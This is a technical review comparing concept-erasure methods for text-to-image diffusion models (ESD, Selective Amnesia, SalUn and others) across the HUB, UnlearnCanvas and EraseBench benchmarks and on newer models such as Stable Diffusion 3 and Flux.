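ESD-x removed Pitt more thoroughly, but a third of its images had no face. Selective Amnesia almost always drew a person, though that person looked like Pitt more often. They differ because only Selective Amnesia is trained with a replacement concept, here "a middle aged man". If images without a face count as zero, the average Pitt score is 0.013 for ESD-x and 0.071 for Selective Amnesia. Selective Amnesia's score is then over five times as high as ESD-x's, compared with under four times when only images with faces are counted. ESD-x is therefore better for an actor who wants his likeness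 gone, but a user who still wants a man in a tuxedo would prefer Selective Amnesia.

The scores may overstate how much of Pitt remains. Most faces score close to zero and a few score high. Heng and Soh looked at the five highest-scoring images from Selective Amnesia and thought only one might pass for him. They were judging five images from their own method, but anyone who repeats the test could easily ask people who haven't been told which model made each image.

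An erased model can also produce too few faceless images. The original model draws no detectable face in about a tenth of cases, perhaps because the prompt calls for a distant figure. A model that changed only the actor's identity would stay near 10%. Selective Amnesia roughly halves that share, and its replacement pictures may be the reason, if most of them are portraits.

Safe Latent Diffusion had the lowest Pitt score and few missing faces, but it may not avoid the trade-off. Heng and Soh found that its faces tended to be distorted, and suspect that this explains its low scores. The detector can't distinguish a distorted Brad Pitt from a realistic face of someone else.

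It also takes no notice of the tuxedo.

### How HUB tests the rest of the prompt

The Holistic Unlearning Benchmark (HUB) by Moon and colleagues tests six aspects of erasure on 33 target concepts, with 16,000 prompts per concept. A language model wrote about 10,000 of each concept's prompts by listing attributes of the target, such as clothing or surroundings, and combining up to three at a time. Another 5,000 are translations of 1,000 of these prompts into five languages, and an attack algorithm generated the last 1,000.

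HUB measures selective alignment on prompts that name the target. A language model lists every physical thing in the prompt except the target and turns each into a question. For a prompt about the video-game character Sonic, the questions might cover his sunglasses, the rock he sits on, the lake and a fish. A vision-language model then answers the questions from the generated image, and the score is the share of "yes" answers. Moon and colleagues used 1,000 prompts per concept and left out unsafe themes, because violence or nudity tends to affect the whole scene.

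The table includes Ablating Concepts (AC), another of the seven methods in the benchmark, because it had the best results.

| Erased concepts | Original model | ESD | Selective Amnesia | AC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten celebrities | 55.5% | 53.9% | 48.2% | 58.7% |
| Ten artists' styles | 57.0% | 55.6% | 51.6% | 60.2% |
| Ten fictional characters | 56.6% | 54.8% | 52.5% | 61.3% |

The original model draws little more than half of the other things in the prompt, so an erased model can score higher. Moon and colleagues suggest that the target competes with these other things for a place in the picture, and that removing it makes them easier to draw. The Pikachu results fit this explanation, since the original model drew 37.1% of the other items in Pikachu prompts and the model drew 66.8% after ESD erased Pikachu. But erasing Buzz Lightyear with ESD lowered the share from 54.2% to 29.8%. The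 average loss is under two points because large gains for some targets offset large losses for others.

Selective Amnesia was good at keeping a person in the picture, but it lost more of the rest of the prompt than ESD did. On celebrity prompts, its score fell 7.3 points, while ESD's fell 1.6. This may be because its 1,000 replacement images are all captioned only "Brad Pitt", which trains the model to generate an ordinary man when given his name, whatever else the prompt contains. The replay images do show other objects, but probably rarely alongside his name.

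The two tests cover different parts of the prompt. Selective alignment leaves out the target, so an image of a tuxedo on a hanger would satisfy it, while an image of a man in a T-shirt would pass the celebrity test. Scoring the same images with both tests would show how often a method's images satisfy both.

HUB's results also contradict the celebrity test on which method removes Pitt better. The detector found Pitt in 7.7% of ESD's images and Jolie in 12.2%, but found neither in Selective Amnesia's. Moon and colleagues used the same detector as the celebrity test, but they used Stable Diffusion 1.5 and different prompts, and reported the share of all images instead of an average over faces. They may also have used a different variant of ESD. Selective Amnesia damaged images badly in their runs, and the detector could fail to recognize an actor in a poorly rendered face, as Heng and Soh suspected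 with Safe Latent Diffusion. A trade-off between removing a person and keeping somebody in the picture is plausible, but one can't assume that Selective Amnesia is always better at the same one of the two.

### Harmless prompts in HUB

Moon and colleagues used 30,000 COCO captions as harmless prompts and scored the resulting images with ImageReward and PickScore. Both models were trained on people's preferences between images made for the same prompt, so their scores reflect how good an image looks as well as how well it matches the prompt. Higher scores are better, and ImageReward scores can be negative.

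| Erased concepts | ImageReward, ESD | ImageReward, Selective Amnesia | PickScore, ESD | PickScore, Selective Amnesia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.172 | 0.172 | 21.475 | 21.475 |
| Celebrities | −0.014 | −0.197 | 21.253 | 20.344 |
| Artists' styles | −0.017 | −0.281 | 21.267 | 20.178 |
| Fictional characters | −0.011 | −0.028 | 21.256 | 20.542 |
| Unsafe themes | −0.284 | −0.781 | 20.913 | 19.539 |

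Selective Amnesia is worse than ESD in all eight comparisons, although it had the better CLIP score in Wu and colleagues' test. This may be partly because the preference models penalise ugly images and CLIP score mostly doesn't. The erasures also differed. Wu and colleagues removed only nudity, while Moon and colleagues removed nudity, violence and disturbing content together and used "people" as Selective Amnesia's replacement. Selective Amnesia's lead in prompt-following therefore appears only in the CLIP scores from Wu and colleagues' test.

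COCO captions are also an easy test, because few of them describe anything close to the erased concept. Moon and colleagues used a harder test, which they call pinpoint-ness. They took the 100 dictionary words nearest to each target by CLIP similarity and generated ten images for each word with the prompt "a photo of [word]". The table shows some of the examples they chose to illustrate the damage, with the number of images out of ten that matched the word.

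| Erased | Prompt word | Original model | ESD | Selective Amnesia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pikachu | banana | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Pikachu | yellow bird | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Mickey Mouse | clown | 8 | 5 | 0 |
| Taylor Swift | rapper | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Unsafe themes | baby | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Unsafe themes | machine | 8 | 0 | 0 |

The overall averages are also bad. The original model got 59.2% of images correct, compared with 26.0% for ESD and 13.1% for Selective Amnesia. (The celebrity and style figures are swapped between the main results and the appendix, which doesn't affect these averages.) The averages are stronger evidence than the examples, because ten images is a small sample and hand-picked examples exaggerate. Still, a model that can no longer draw a baby after unsafe content is erased has a serious prompt-following problem, and everyday captions are a poor way to detect it.

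### ESD and Selective Amnesia on every HUB measure

The next table averages each result over the four concept categories, weighted equally. The three unsafe themes therefore count as much as the ten celebrities, which raises Selective Amnesia's FID above its average over individual concepts. Ranks are out of seven methods.

| Measure | Original model | ESD | Selective Amnesia | Rank of ESD | Rank of Selective Amnesia |
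|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images that still show the target | 64.9% | 14.3% | 17.3% | 2 | 4 |
| FID on COCO captions | 13.20 | 14.53 | 32.57 | 3 | 7 |
| Aesthetic score on target prompts | 5.34 | 5.27 | 5.10 | 5 | 7 |
| ImageReward on COCO captions | 0.172 | −0.082 | −0.322 | 5 | 6 |
| Selective alignment | 56.4% | 54.8% | 50.8% | 5 | 6 |
| Pinpoint-ness | 59.2% | 26.0% | 13.1% | 6 | 7 |
| Target shown, translated prompts | 48.9% | 6.9% | 8.0% | 2 | 3 |
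| Target shown, attack prompts | 49.1% | 14.8% | 16.6% | 3 | 4 |
| Computing time, minutes | 0 | 106 | 29,980 | 5 | 7 |

ESD is ahead on every measure, but not in every category. Selective Amnesia did better on celebrities, who remained in 0.2% of its images and 8.5% of ESD's. ESD did better on artists' styles, which remained in 9.8% of its images and 19.9% of Selective Amnesia's, and on fictional characters, which remained in 4.7% and 16.3% respectively. The style and character figures depend on a vision-language model that missed about one target in six when Moon and colleagues tested it on labelled images, so the true shares may be somewhat higher.

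Both methods did badly on unsafe themes, and the content still appeared in 34.3% of ESD's images and 32.7% of Selective Amnesia's. Moon and colleagues also ran the I2P prompts, and ESD did better on these, with 18.9% against Selective Amnesia's 25.7%. HUB's prompts describe unsafe scenes more directly than I2P's, so these results agree with Heng and Soh's observation that Selective Amnesia works least well when a prompt only hints at nudity.

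Translating a prompt into Spanish, French, German, Italian or Portuguese didn't bring back concepts erased by ESD or Selective Amnesia, although both methods had trained on English words. The attack prompts come from Ring-A-Bell, an algorithm that adjusts a random prompt until CLIP's text encoder places it close to the target. They worked mainly on unsafe themes, producing the erased content in 47.6% of ESD's images and 44.7% of Selective Amnesia's.

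Selective Amnesia may not need the roughly 500 GPU-hours it took in HUB. Heng and Soh report about 20 hours of training on four GPUs, or 80 GPU-hours, and say that early experiments with other settings needed only 12. Their figures may not include the Fisher calculation, but a careful user could probably still use far fewer than 500 GPU-hours.

ESD has an average rank of 4.0 over the nine measures, and Selective Amnesia 5.7. UCE, which calculates its new weights with a formula instead of training, has the best average, 2.8, but it only reduced the share of images with unsafe content from 64.7% to 60.3%. The individual measures are much more useful than the average. Erasure improves a method's rank on only three of the nine, so a method can rank well by changing very little. If included in the ranking, the unedited model comes second of eight with an average of 3.9, ahead of ESD.

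HUB's seven methods do not include SalUn or EraseDiff. AC is the nearest substitute, because it also trains the prediction for the target prompt to match the prediction for a replacement prompt, and blocks gradients through the replacement. AC kept the rest of the prompt better than any other method but still showed the target in 30.1% of images, about twice ESD's share. SalUn and EraseDiff erase nudity far more aggressively than AC, and their retained images cover a narrow range, so they may well lose more of the prompt. For now, the best evidence on how they follow prompts is a CLIP score on everyday captions.

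## Consistency with the original model

An erased model is consistent with the original if it generates the same image as the original from the same prompt and random seed, except when the prompt calls for the erased concept. The seed fixes the starting noise and any noise the sampler adds later, so a visible difference between the two images comes from the changed weights.

FID and the CLIP score don't measure consistency with the original model, because an edited model could change every picture and leave both scores almost unchanged. Running the unedited model twice on the same 30,000 captions, with new seeds the second time, gives nearly the same FID against photographs and nearly the same CLIP score, but hardly any picture matches its counterpart from the first run.

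The two scores can also fail to reflect a loss of ability. This happened when Gandikota and colleagues erased nudity with ESD-u, which made ordinary objects harder to recognise.

### LPIPS and retain accuracy

LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) estimates how different two pictures look to a person. It runs both through an image classifier and keeps the features from several layers. Each layer gives a grid of locations with a list of feature values at each one. LPIPS scales every list to length one and compares the two pictures location by location:

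$$d(x, x') = \sum_l \frac{1}{H_l W_l} \sum_{h,w} \big\| w_l \odot (\hat{y}^{\,l}_{hw} - \hat{y}'^{\,l}_{hw}) \big\|_2^2$$

Here $\hat{y}^{\,l}_{hw}$ is the scaled list for picture $x$ at row $h$ and column $w$ of layer $l$. The layer's grid has $H_l$ rows and $W_l$ columns, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The weights $w_l$ come from people's judgements of which of two distorted patches looks more like a reference patch. A distance of zero means the weighted features are identical.

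A single layer with two locations, two features and weights of 1 gives a simple example. If the pictures agree at one location and have the features (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) at the other, the squared difference there is 0.4, and LPIPS, which averages over the locations, is 0.2. If the original instead has (1, 0) on the left and (0, 1) on the right, and the edited picture has them swapped, LPIPS is 2, although both pictures contain the same things.

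This strictness matters for diffusion models because each generation step starts from the result of the previous one, so a small change in an early prediction can put the dog on the other side of the park. An illustrator who has saved a prompt and seed to reproduce a character would care about such a change, but most users wouldn't. An LPIPS value is easier to interpret alongside the LPIPS distance between two pictures the original model makes from the same prompt but different seeds. If an edited model's score is close to that distance, it has kept little of the original's composition.

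Retain accuracy is much more lenient. It measures how often a classifier still recognises what the prompt asked for, so an image with a recognisable dog passes even if the dog is in a different position from the one in the original model's image. Interpreting the figure requires the original model's accuracy, because the original also fails on some prompts. The result also depends on which concepts the tester chooses. A method may preserve unrelated concepts but damage ones closely related to the target, or do well only on the concepts it was trained to preserve.

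### How ESD affects classes it wasn't asked to erase

In Gandikota and colleagues' Imagenette test, ESD-u lowered retain accuracy from 78.2% to 63.2%, so the model produced about a fifth fewer recognisable pictures of the other classes. The loss varied a lot with the erased class.

| Erased class | Erased class still recognised | Other nine classes, original model | Other nine classes, after erasure | Loss in points |
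|---|---|---|---|---|
| French horn | 0.4% | 75.8% | 49.4% | 26.4 |
| Garbage truck | 10.4% | 77.4% | 51.5% | 25.9 |
| Cassette player | 0.6% | 85.1% | 64.5% | 20.6 |
| English springer | 6.2% | 76.6% | 62.6% | 14.0 |
| Gas pump | 8.6% | 78.5% | 66.5% | 12.0 |
| Tench | 9.6% | 78.2% | 66.6% | 11.6 |
| Chain saw | 6.0% | 79.6% | 68.2% | 11.4 |
| Parachute | 23.8% | 76.0% | 65.4% | 10.6 |
| Golf ball | 5.8% | 76.1% | 65.6% | 10.5 |
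| Church | 54.2% | 78.7% | 71.6% | 7.1 |

ESD did the most damage to the other nine classes when it erased the French horn, even though none of them looks much like one. The damage depends partly on how completely ESD erases a class. It erased the French horn most completely, while it erased the church least completely and did the least damage. But ESD also removed nearly all the golf balls, and the other classes dropped by only 10.5 points. A user who wants to erase an object with ESD-u would have to measure the side effects, because there is no obvious way to predict them.

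### Selective Amnesia and the wrong actress

Heng and Soh use the term "concept leakage" for slight changes in how the model draws celebrities who resemble the erased one. For example, erasing Angelina Jolie slightly changed the model's images of Jennifer Aniston. The random replay prompts probably did little to prevent this.

They call leakage a double-edged sword, because it also lets the erasure affect pictures of Jolie whose prompts don't name her, such as those for the film *Maleficent*. No measure of consistency can separate the good effect from the bad one by itself. LPIPS would rise for both Aniston and *Maleficent*, so somebody has to decide beforehand which of the two should change.

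Running a celebrity detector on pictures of several hundred people before and after erasure would show how far leakage spreads and whether resemblance predicts it.

### UnlearnCanvas

Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2024) give the widest comparison of ESD, SalUn and EraseDiff on retain accuracy in *UNLEARNCANVAS*. They built a test in which every picture is labelled with both an object and a style. They collected 20 photographs of each of 20 objects, including dogs, towers, sandwiches and the sea, and used a commercial image editor, Fotor, to redraw every photograph in 60 styles, producing 24,000 stylised pictures.

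They then trained Stable Diffusion v1.5 on this collection for 20,000 steps, with captions naming the object and the style, and trained classifiers to recognise both. Real paintings would have been a poor basis for the style labels. When Zhang and colleagues tuned the same model on WikiArt, a collection of artists' works, a classifier matched only 41.2% of the generated pictures to the right artist. With the Fotor styles, 98.8% were matched to the right style. However, "Van Gogh" here means a uniform filter, which is probably easier to recognise, and perhaps easier to erase, than a painter's whole output.

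The benchmark covers nine erasure methods but not Selective Amnesia, which Zhang and colleagues left out because it took too much computing power and time. Each method erased one concept at a time, chosen from 50 of the styles and all 20 objects. Besides UA, the classifiers were used to measure two kinds of retain accuracy. Same-domain retain accuracy covers other concepts of the same kind as the erased one, while cross-domain retain accuracy covers concepts of the other kind. If dogs are erased, for example, cats count toward the first and the crayon style toward the second.

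| Method | Erased | UA | Same-domain retain accuracy | Cross-domain retain accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | Objects | 92.15% | 55.78% | 44.23% |
| SalUn | Objects | 86.91% | 96.35% | 99.59% |
| EraseDiff | Objects | 86.67% | 94.03% | 48.48% |
| ESD | Styles | 98.58% | 80.97% | 93.96% |
| SalUn | Styles | 86.26% | 90.39% | 95.08% |
| EraseDiff | Styles | 92.42% | 73.91% | 98.93% |

SalUn is far ahead on objects. It removes slightly less than ESD but keeps nearly everything else, whereas ESD loses almost half of the other objects and more than half of the styles. The three methods are much closer on styles, where ESD's UA is 12 points higher than SalUn's.

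In four of the six rows above, same-domain concepts are harder to keep than cross-domain ones. Zhang and colleagues conclude the opposite, which is true of several other methods in their benchmark. EraseDiff keeps objects but damages styles. Whichever kind of concept it erases, at least 94% of objects stay recognisable, while the figure for styles drops to 74% or 48%. With ESD, erasing an object does more harm to other objects and styles than erasing a style does.

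ESD's losses are also surprising because Zhang and colleagues followed its developers' advice and used ESD-x, which ought to protect prompts that don't name the target. It seems to do so for styles but not for objects. One possible reason is that the tuned model has a tiny vocabulary and its captions all follow one pattern. A change to its response to "an image of dogs" may therefore carry over to "an image of cats" more easily than in ordinary Stable Diffusion.

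The set-up also favoured SalUn somewhat. Zhang and colleagues ran a grid search over its mask size, learning rate and strength, while ESD otherwise kept the settings from its paper. Tuning might account for a few points, but it is unlikely to account for 40.

FID, averaged over style and object erasures, was 61.05 for SalUn, 65.55 for ESD and 81.42 for EraseDiff. EraseDiff's FID was 20 points worse than SalUn's here but 8 points better on everyday captions after nudity erasure, so the ranking of these two methods depends on the task.

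High retain accuracy is of little use without decent unlearning accuracy (UA), because a method that changed nothing would also keep all the other objects. SEOT, which suppresses part of the prompt without changing the weights, kept 95.57% of the other objects but removed the target in only 23.25% of images.

### Sea, trees and eleven other things

Zhang and colleagues also looked at which label the classifier gave to pictures of an erased object. After ESD, the most common new label was nearly always "sea" or "trees". After SalUn, the erased objects turned into eleven different ones.

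They attribute the difference to the training rules. ESD has no replacement concept, so it produces pictures with no clear object, only textures that look like waves or foliage. SalUn has one, so its pictures keep the outline of some object and more of the requested style. After dogs have been erased, a prompt for a dog in the sketch style is therefore more likely to produce a sketch of something with SalUn than with ESD.

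The labels are a rough guide to what the pictures show. The classifier can assign only 20 object labels, and it would naturally label a shapeless texture "sea" or "trees". The drift does explain ESD's unusually low UA when the object to erase was the sea itself, since the pictures still looked like waves.

### Narrow targets and long lists

Erasing one combination, such as dogs in the style of Van Gogh, is a harder test of precision because the edited model should still generate cats in that style and dogs in other styles. Zhang and colleagues tried this with 50 combinations.

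| Method | UA | Same style, other objects | Same object, other styles | Unrelated prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 91.42% | 4.88% | 14.72% | 84.38% |
| SalUn | 42.21% | 62.45% | 70.93% | 87.28% |
| EraseDiff | 71.33% | 35.23% | 26.32% | 51.52% |

ESD removed the combination of style and object by removing nearly everything in the style and most pictures of the object. Zhang and colleagues suggest that ESD cannot learn the limits of the target from a single prompt, which seems right. Their average over unrelated prompts is a respectable 84%, which does not reflect this loss.

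SalUn looks far more precise but also far less effective, partly because of how the test is scored. A picture counts as successful forgetting only if it shows neither the object nor the style. A dog in an ordinary photographic style would therefore count as a failure, even though a careful erasure might produce exactly that. This scoring gives higher unlearning accuracy (UA) to methods that erase more than they need to.

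Repeated erasure is a more practical concern, because someone who removes one artist will probably be asked to remove others. Zhang and colleagues had each method erase six styles, starting each erasure from the model left by the previous one. The retain accuracy in the next table averages the same-domain and cross-domain figures.

| Method | After 1 style | After 2 | After 3 | After 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
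| ESD | 77.46% | 52.94% | 35.99% | 18.69% |
| SalUn | 85.43% | 80.32% | 71.42% | 63.24% |
| EraseDiff | 92.34% | 89.37% | 14.35% | 12.82% |

ESD declined steadily. EraseDiff started best but collapsed at the third request, so a test on two artists would not have revealed this. SalUn was the most durable of the three, but it had dropped to 60.19% after six styles. Erased styles also started to come back. By the sixth request, UA for the first style had fallen from 100% to 75% with ESD and from 84% to 64% with SalUn.

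### SalUn outside its retained data

SalUn trains on retained data, so its lead in UnlearnCanvas may come partly from being tested on the concepts it trained on. *Compensation-free Machine Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the benchmark does test SalUn on those concepts. In the paper's run, which followed the benchmark's own implementation, SalUn trained on images of the benchmark's 20 objects while it forgot the Van Gogh style. The benchmark uses the same 20 objects to measure cross-domain retain accuracy after a style is erased.

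Cheng and colleagues also tested the same tuned model on COCO captions, which describe ordinary scenes such as a kitchen or a motorcycle on display. They compared SalUn with their own method, MiM-MU, which uses no retained data and trains the edited model's prediction for the target prompt to match the original model's unprompted prediction.

| Model | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned model before erasure | 37.31 | 0.2780 |
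| SalUn | 49.74 | 0.2761 |
| MiM-MU | 34.42 | 0.2780 |

SalUn raised the FID by a third. The sample pictures show distorted objects, and some don't match their captions, though the CLIP score hardly changed. The starting FID of 37.31 was already poor, partly because training on stylised pictures had made the model worse at ordinary ones. The sample may also have been small, since the paper's notes on its data mention a subset of 1,000 captions.

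MiM-MU's result isn't evidence of perfect consistency either. A model that produced the same images as the tuned model would have an FID of 37.31, but MiM-MU's is lower, so its images changed. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the erasure undid some of the damage from the tuning, so the change may well be an improvement.

A second experiment controlled which classes SalUn was trained to retain, using three collections of closely related classes: dog breeds, flower species and bird species. When SalUn erased a class, its retained data included the other classes in the same collection but none from the other two collections.

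| Collection | Method | UA | Accuracy on neighbours | Accuracy on other classes | FID on neighbours | FID on other classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | SalUn | 95.83% | 35.83% | 65.61% | 108.19 | 54.06 |
| Dogs | MiM-MU | 100.00% | 37.50% | 70.00% | 92.46 | 42.42 |
| Flowers | SalUn | 66.67% | 44.17% | 67.81% | 131.83 | 64.93 |
| Flowers | MiM-MU | 100.00% | 43.33% | 68.54% | 130.99 | 58.51 |
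| Birds | SalUn | 91.67% | 78.33% | 68.30% | 52.56 | 42.04 |
| Birds | MiM-MU | 95.83% | 47.50% | 67.42% | 56.61 | 16.30 |

The results for birds are the clearest sign that training on retained data helps preserve the concepts the data cover. SalUn, whose retained data included the neighbouring species, kept 78% of them, while MiM-MU, which used no retained data, kept fewer than half. For dogs and flowers, the retained data gave SalUn no visible advantage.

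MiM-MU and SalUn have similar accuracy on classes that were not included in SalUn's fine-tuning. MiM-MU leads by 4.4 points on dogs and 0.7 on flowers, and SalUn leads by 0.9 on birds. But SalUn's FID is worse by 12 points on dogs, 6 on flowers and 26 on birds. Cheng and colleagues point to oversaturated colours, blurred edges and missing backgrounds in SalUn's images. A classifier can still recognise a bird in such an image, so retain accuracy would not reflect the damage.

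The paper somewhat overstates its case by reporting lower FIDs for MiM-MU throughout, since SalUn has the better FID on neighbouring birds. The comparison also omits the unedited model's accuracy, so readers can't tell how much either method lost. Cheng and colleagues also have a rival method to promote. On UnlearnCanvas, MiM-MU removed about 80% of styles and 81% of objects, less than SalUn did, and erasing less should do less damage anyway.

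Still, the main finding is believable because it fits SalUn's poor FID on everyday captions after it was trained only on pictures of clothed people.

Overlap can't fully explain SalUn's high scores, though. After SalUn erased a style, 90% of the other styles were still recognisable, and according to Cheng and colleagues, those styles weren't in its retained data. EraseDiff also trains on retained data, but it lost half of the styles when it erased objects. SalUn's mask, or the grid search for its settings, may have contributed to its scores.

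Training on retained data is a legitimate part of the method. That data can cover every concept on a list of 70, but not everything Stable Diffusion can draw, so a score on concepts the model was trained to retain is closer to a best case than to an average. A benchmark could report separate retain accuracies for concepts inside and outside the retained data. UnlearnCanvas already has suitable material, because Zhang and colleagues set aside ten of the 60 styles for later tests of generalisation.

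When Cheng and colleagues used SalUn to erase six styles at once, it kept 98.56% of the other styles and 98.92% of the objects, but its UA was only 10.83%. They suspect that the gradients for different styles partly cancel out when SalUn computes its mask, which would freeze weights that needed to change. The fixed share of weights that SalUn trains may also be too small for six styles.

### Close relatives of the target

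The objects in UnlearnCanvas are mostly unrelated, such as sandwiches and waterfalls. Erasure is more likely to harm concepts closely related to the target. Bui and colleagues found that erasing one dog breed harmed the others, and ESD's poor score on neighbouring words in HUB also suggests this pattern. *EraseBench* (Amara, Humayun and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark specifically for related concepts, with over 100 concepts and more than 1,000 prompts. Of the four methods compared in this report, it tested only ESD.

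They distinguish four kinds of related concepts: things that look alike, artists with similar styles, things in the same category, and things that merely occur together, such as the sun and the moon. After each erasure, they generated ten pictures per prompt and classified them with CLIP. The table also includes UCE, which calculates its new weights with a formula, because it preserved related concepts best.

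| Relationship | Example: erased, then tested | Original model | ESD | UCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar-looking objects | Cat, tiger | 85.0% | 65.9% | 82.7% |
| Similar artists | Van Gogh, Cézanne | 69.1% | 40.3% | 61.0% |
| Same category | Goldfish, koi | 92.1% | 65.1% | 87.5% |
| Paired concepts | Sun, moon | 88.5% | 70.6% | 86.1% |

ESD lost between 18 and 29 points. The loss was almost as large on paired concepts as on similar-looking objects, so visual resemblance alone doesn't explain the damage. Words that often appear together in captions may also share weights.

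In Amara and colleagues' tests, erasing an artist's style did the most damage to the styles of similar artists. Gandikota and colleagues' panel saw only a small loss for artists whom ESD-x hadn't erased, but the two results are compatible because the studies chose artists differently. The panel's pictures came from models that had erased a different artist chosen at random, while Amara and colleagues deliberately picked artists with similar styles. An erasure can therefore leave most artists' styles nearly intact and still badly degrade the few closest to the target.

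ESD's erasure was also too narrow. In their tests on similar-looking objects, Amara and colleagues included near-synonyms of the target, such as "kitten" and "tabby" for a cat, which ESD should also have removed. CLIP still recognised these in 50.5% of pictures, down from 90.2%, even though the model lost nearly a quarter of the tigers and other lookalikes it could draw before.

Preserving some prompts doesn't necessarily preserve related ones. AdvUnlearn, another method in the benchmark, combines ESD's objective with training against attacks and a set of prompts to preserve, which excludes prompts related to the target. It kept less than ESD in all four groups, including only 27.4% for similar artists. Its stronger erasure may be the main cause, but the result is also consistent with retained data protecting little beyond what they contain.

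UCE loses only 2 to 8 points, partly because it erases less. CLIP still recognised the target object in 41.8% of its pictures, compared with 24.5% for ESD. The concepts UCE was supposed to keep, such as tigers, were usually still recognisable, but people noticed a drop in quality. Amara and colleagues showed 11 people 50 pairs of pictures of these concepts, one from the original model and one from the edited model, in random order. The participants judged the original model's picture to be of better quality in 74.2% of their answers and favoured the edited model's in only 10.4%.

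## Later image models and newer erasure methods

Nearly all the results so far come from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, which date from 2022. Newer open models such as Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux use a different network and training objective, so a method's ranking on version 1.4 may not carry over. There is little evidence on whether it does. Researchers have tested ESD and SalUn on Stable Diffusion 3 and ESD on Flux, but their comparisons leave out Selective Amnesia and EraseDiff.

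### Transformers and flow matching

Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux both replace the U-Net with a transformer, the kind of network behind large language models. As Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe in *EraseAnything++*, Stable Diffusion 3 cuts the latent into two-by-two patches, turns each patch into a vector, and processes these vectors together with those of the prompt. Its attention, called joint attention, runs over the whole sequence, so text and image influence each other in the same layers. The model's three text encoders are two versions of CLIP and the language model T5. Flux scales the design up to 12 billion weights, about 11 times as many as Stable Diffusion 1.4.

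The training objective is flow matching. It mixes the clean latent $z_0$ with noise $\epsilon$ along a straight line:

$$z_t = (1-\sigma_t)\,z_0 + \sigma_t\,\epsilon$$

Here $\sigma_t$ runs from 0 for a clean image to 1 for pure noise. The network predicts the velocity $v = z_0 - \epsilon$, which points from the noise to the image. Suppose one number in the latent is 0.8 in the clean image and −0.4 in the noise. Halfway between them, at $\sigma_t = 0.5$, it is 0.2. At that point, a noise-prediction model should output −0.4, and a flow-matching model should output 1.2.

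### Is ESD incompatible with the new design?

Kumar, Dziedzic and colleagues (2025), in *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words*, looked for ways to stop image models from writing insults and slurs in images. They tried ESD only on Stable Diffusion 1.4 because they considered it incompatible with Stable Diffusion 3. They argue that ESD needs a fixed noise schedule, whereas the newer model's sampler adapts its schedule. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections*, left ESD out of their Flux tests because it works on predicted noise, while Flux predicts velocities.

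Neither argument rules ESD out. For a given latent and time step, a simple formula converts noise into velocity:

$$v = \frac{z_t - \epsilon}{1-\sigma_t}$$

ESD's target gives the original model's prediction without the prompt a weight of $1+\eta$ and its prediction with the prompt a weight of $-\eta$. These weights add up to one, so the same rule works on velocities. In the earlier example, the original model predicted 0.2 without the prompt and 0.5 with it, which gave a target of −0.1 at $\eta = 1$. If the latent value is 0.6 and $\sigma_t$ is 0.5, the corresponding velocities are 0.8 and 0.2, respectively, and ESD's rule gives $0.8 - (0.2 - 0.8) = 1.4$, which is the velocity for a noise of −0.1. The rule also works with an adaptive schedule, because the frozen copy and the edited copy receive the same latent at the same time step.

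The conversion changes how much each step counts in training. A squared error in velocity equals the squared error in noise divided by $(1-\sigma_t)^2$, so the noisiest steps dominate more than before. Settings tuned on Stable Diffusion 1.4 may therefore work badly on a newer model.

Two other parts of ESD depend on the old design. The choice between ESD-x and ESD-u requires separate cross-attention layers, which Flux lacks, as Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models*. ESD also benefits from guidance, which amplifies its change 7.5 times at the usual scale on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Flux Schnell, a fast version of Flux, normally runs at a scale of 1, which does not amplify the change.

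Selective Amnesia, SalUn and EraseDiff should in principle be easier to transfer, because they rely on the model's training loss and its gradients, and the flow-matching loss can replace the original loss. Compute is a bigger obstacle for Selective Amnesia, which needs a Fisher value for every weight it trains and was already the slowest of the four.

### ESD and SalUn on Stable Diffusion 3

In *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) adapted ESD and SalUn to Stable Diffusion 3 and compared them with their own method, CeFlune. They erased six concepts one at a time: nudity, Van Gogh's style, churches, garbage trucks, parachutes and tench. The erasure rate below is the share of images in which a detector doesn't find the concept, measured on 200 prompts per concept. The CLIP score is measured on 200 COCO captions.

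| Method | Erasure rate, version 1.4 | CLIP score, version 1.4 | Erasure rate, version 3 | CLIP score, version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 14.17% | 25.75 | 31.42% | 25.37 |
| ESD | 86.00% | 24.99 | 95.83% | 21.36 |
| SalUn | 86.67% | 25.50 | 92.75% | 25.82 |
| CeFlune | 96.83% | 24.57 | 96.83% | 24.83 |

ESD can erase concepts from Stable Diffusion 3, but erasing some of them badly damages the model's other images. The original model has a CLIP score of 25.37 on everyday captions. The score stayed the same when ESD erased nudity, but fell to 17.88 when it erased parachutes and to 14.54 when it erased Van Gogh. SAeUron, another method in the tests, scored about that low on version 1.4, where it had lost every unrelated object it was checked on. A score near 14 means that the pictures have almost nothing to do with their captions, so ESD's 100% erasure rate for Van Gogh has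 no practical value.

So Kumar and colleagues were wrong to call erasure with ESD unfeasible here, though they had reason to expect trouble. The collapse may also come from the adaptation, which wasn't made by ESD's developers, who might have chosen better settings.

SalUn did much better. Its average CLIP score was the highest of the 12 methods tested on Stable Diffusion 3, and it beat seven of the others on both measures. CeFlune erased about four percentage points more, but its CLIP score was one point lower. SalUn is still competitive on this evidence, but Li and colleagues don't report FID, the measure on which it did badly in the four-method comparison on version 1.4.

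ESD and SalUn also switched order on nudity. SalUn led by 90.5% to 68.5% on version 1.4, consistent with the earlier tests, but ESD led by 85.0% to 80.5% on version 3. With 200 images per method, ESD's lead could be chance, but SalUn's large lead did disappear.

The models also produced different amounts of nudity before erasure. Li and colleagues had selected prompts that reliably produced it on version 1.4, but the detector found none in 52.5% of Stable Diffusion 3's images. ESD left 32% of the nudity that the original version 3 produced, and SalUn left 41%.

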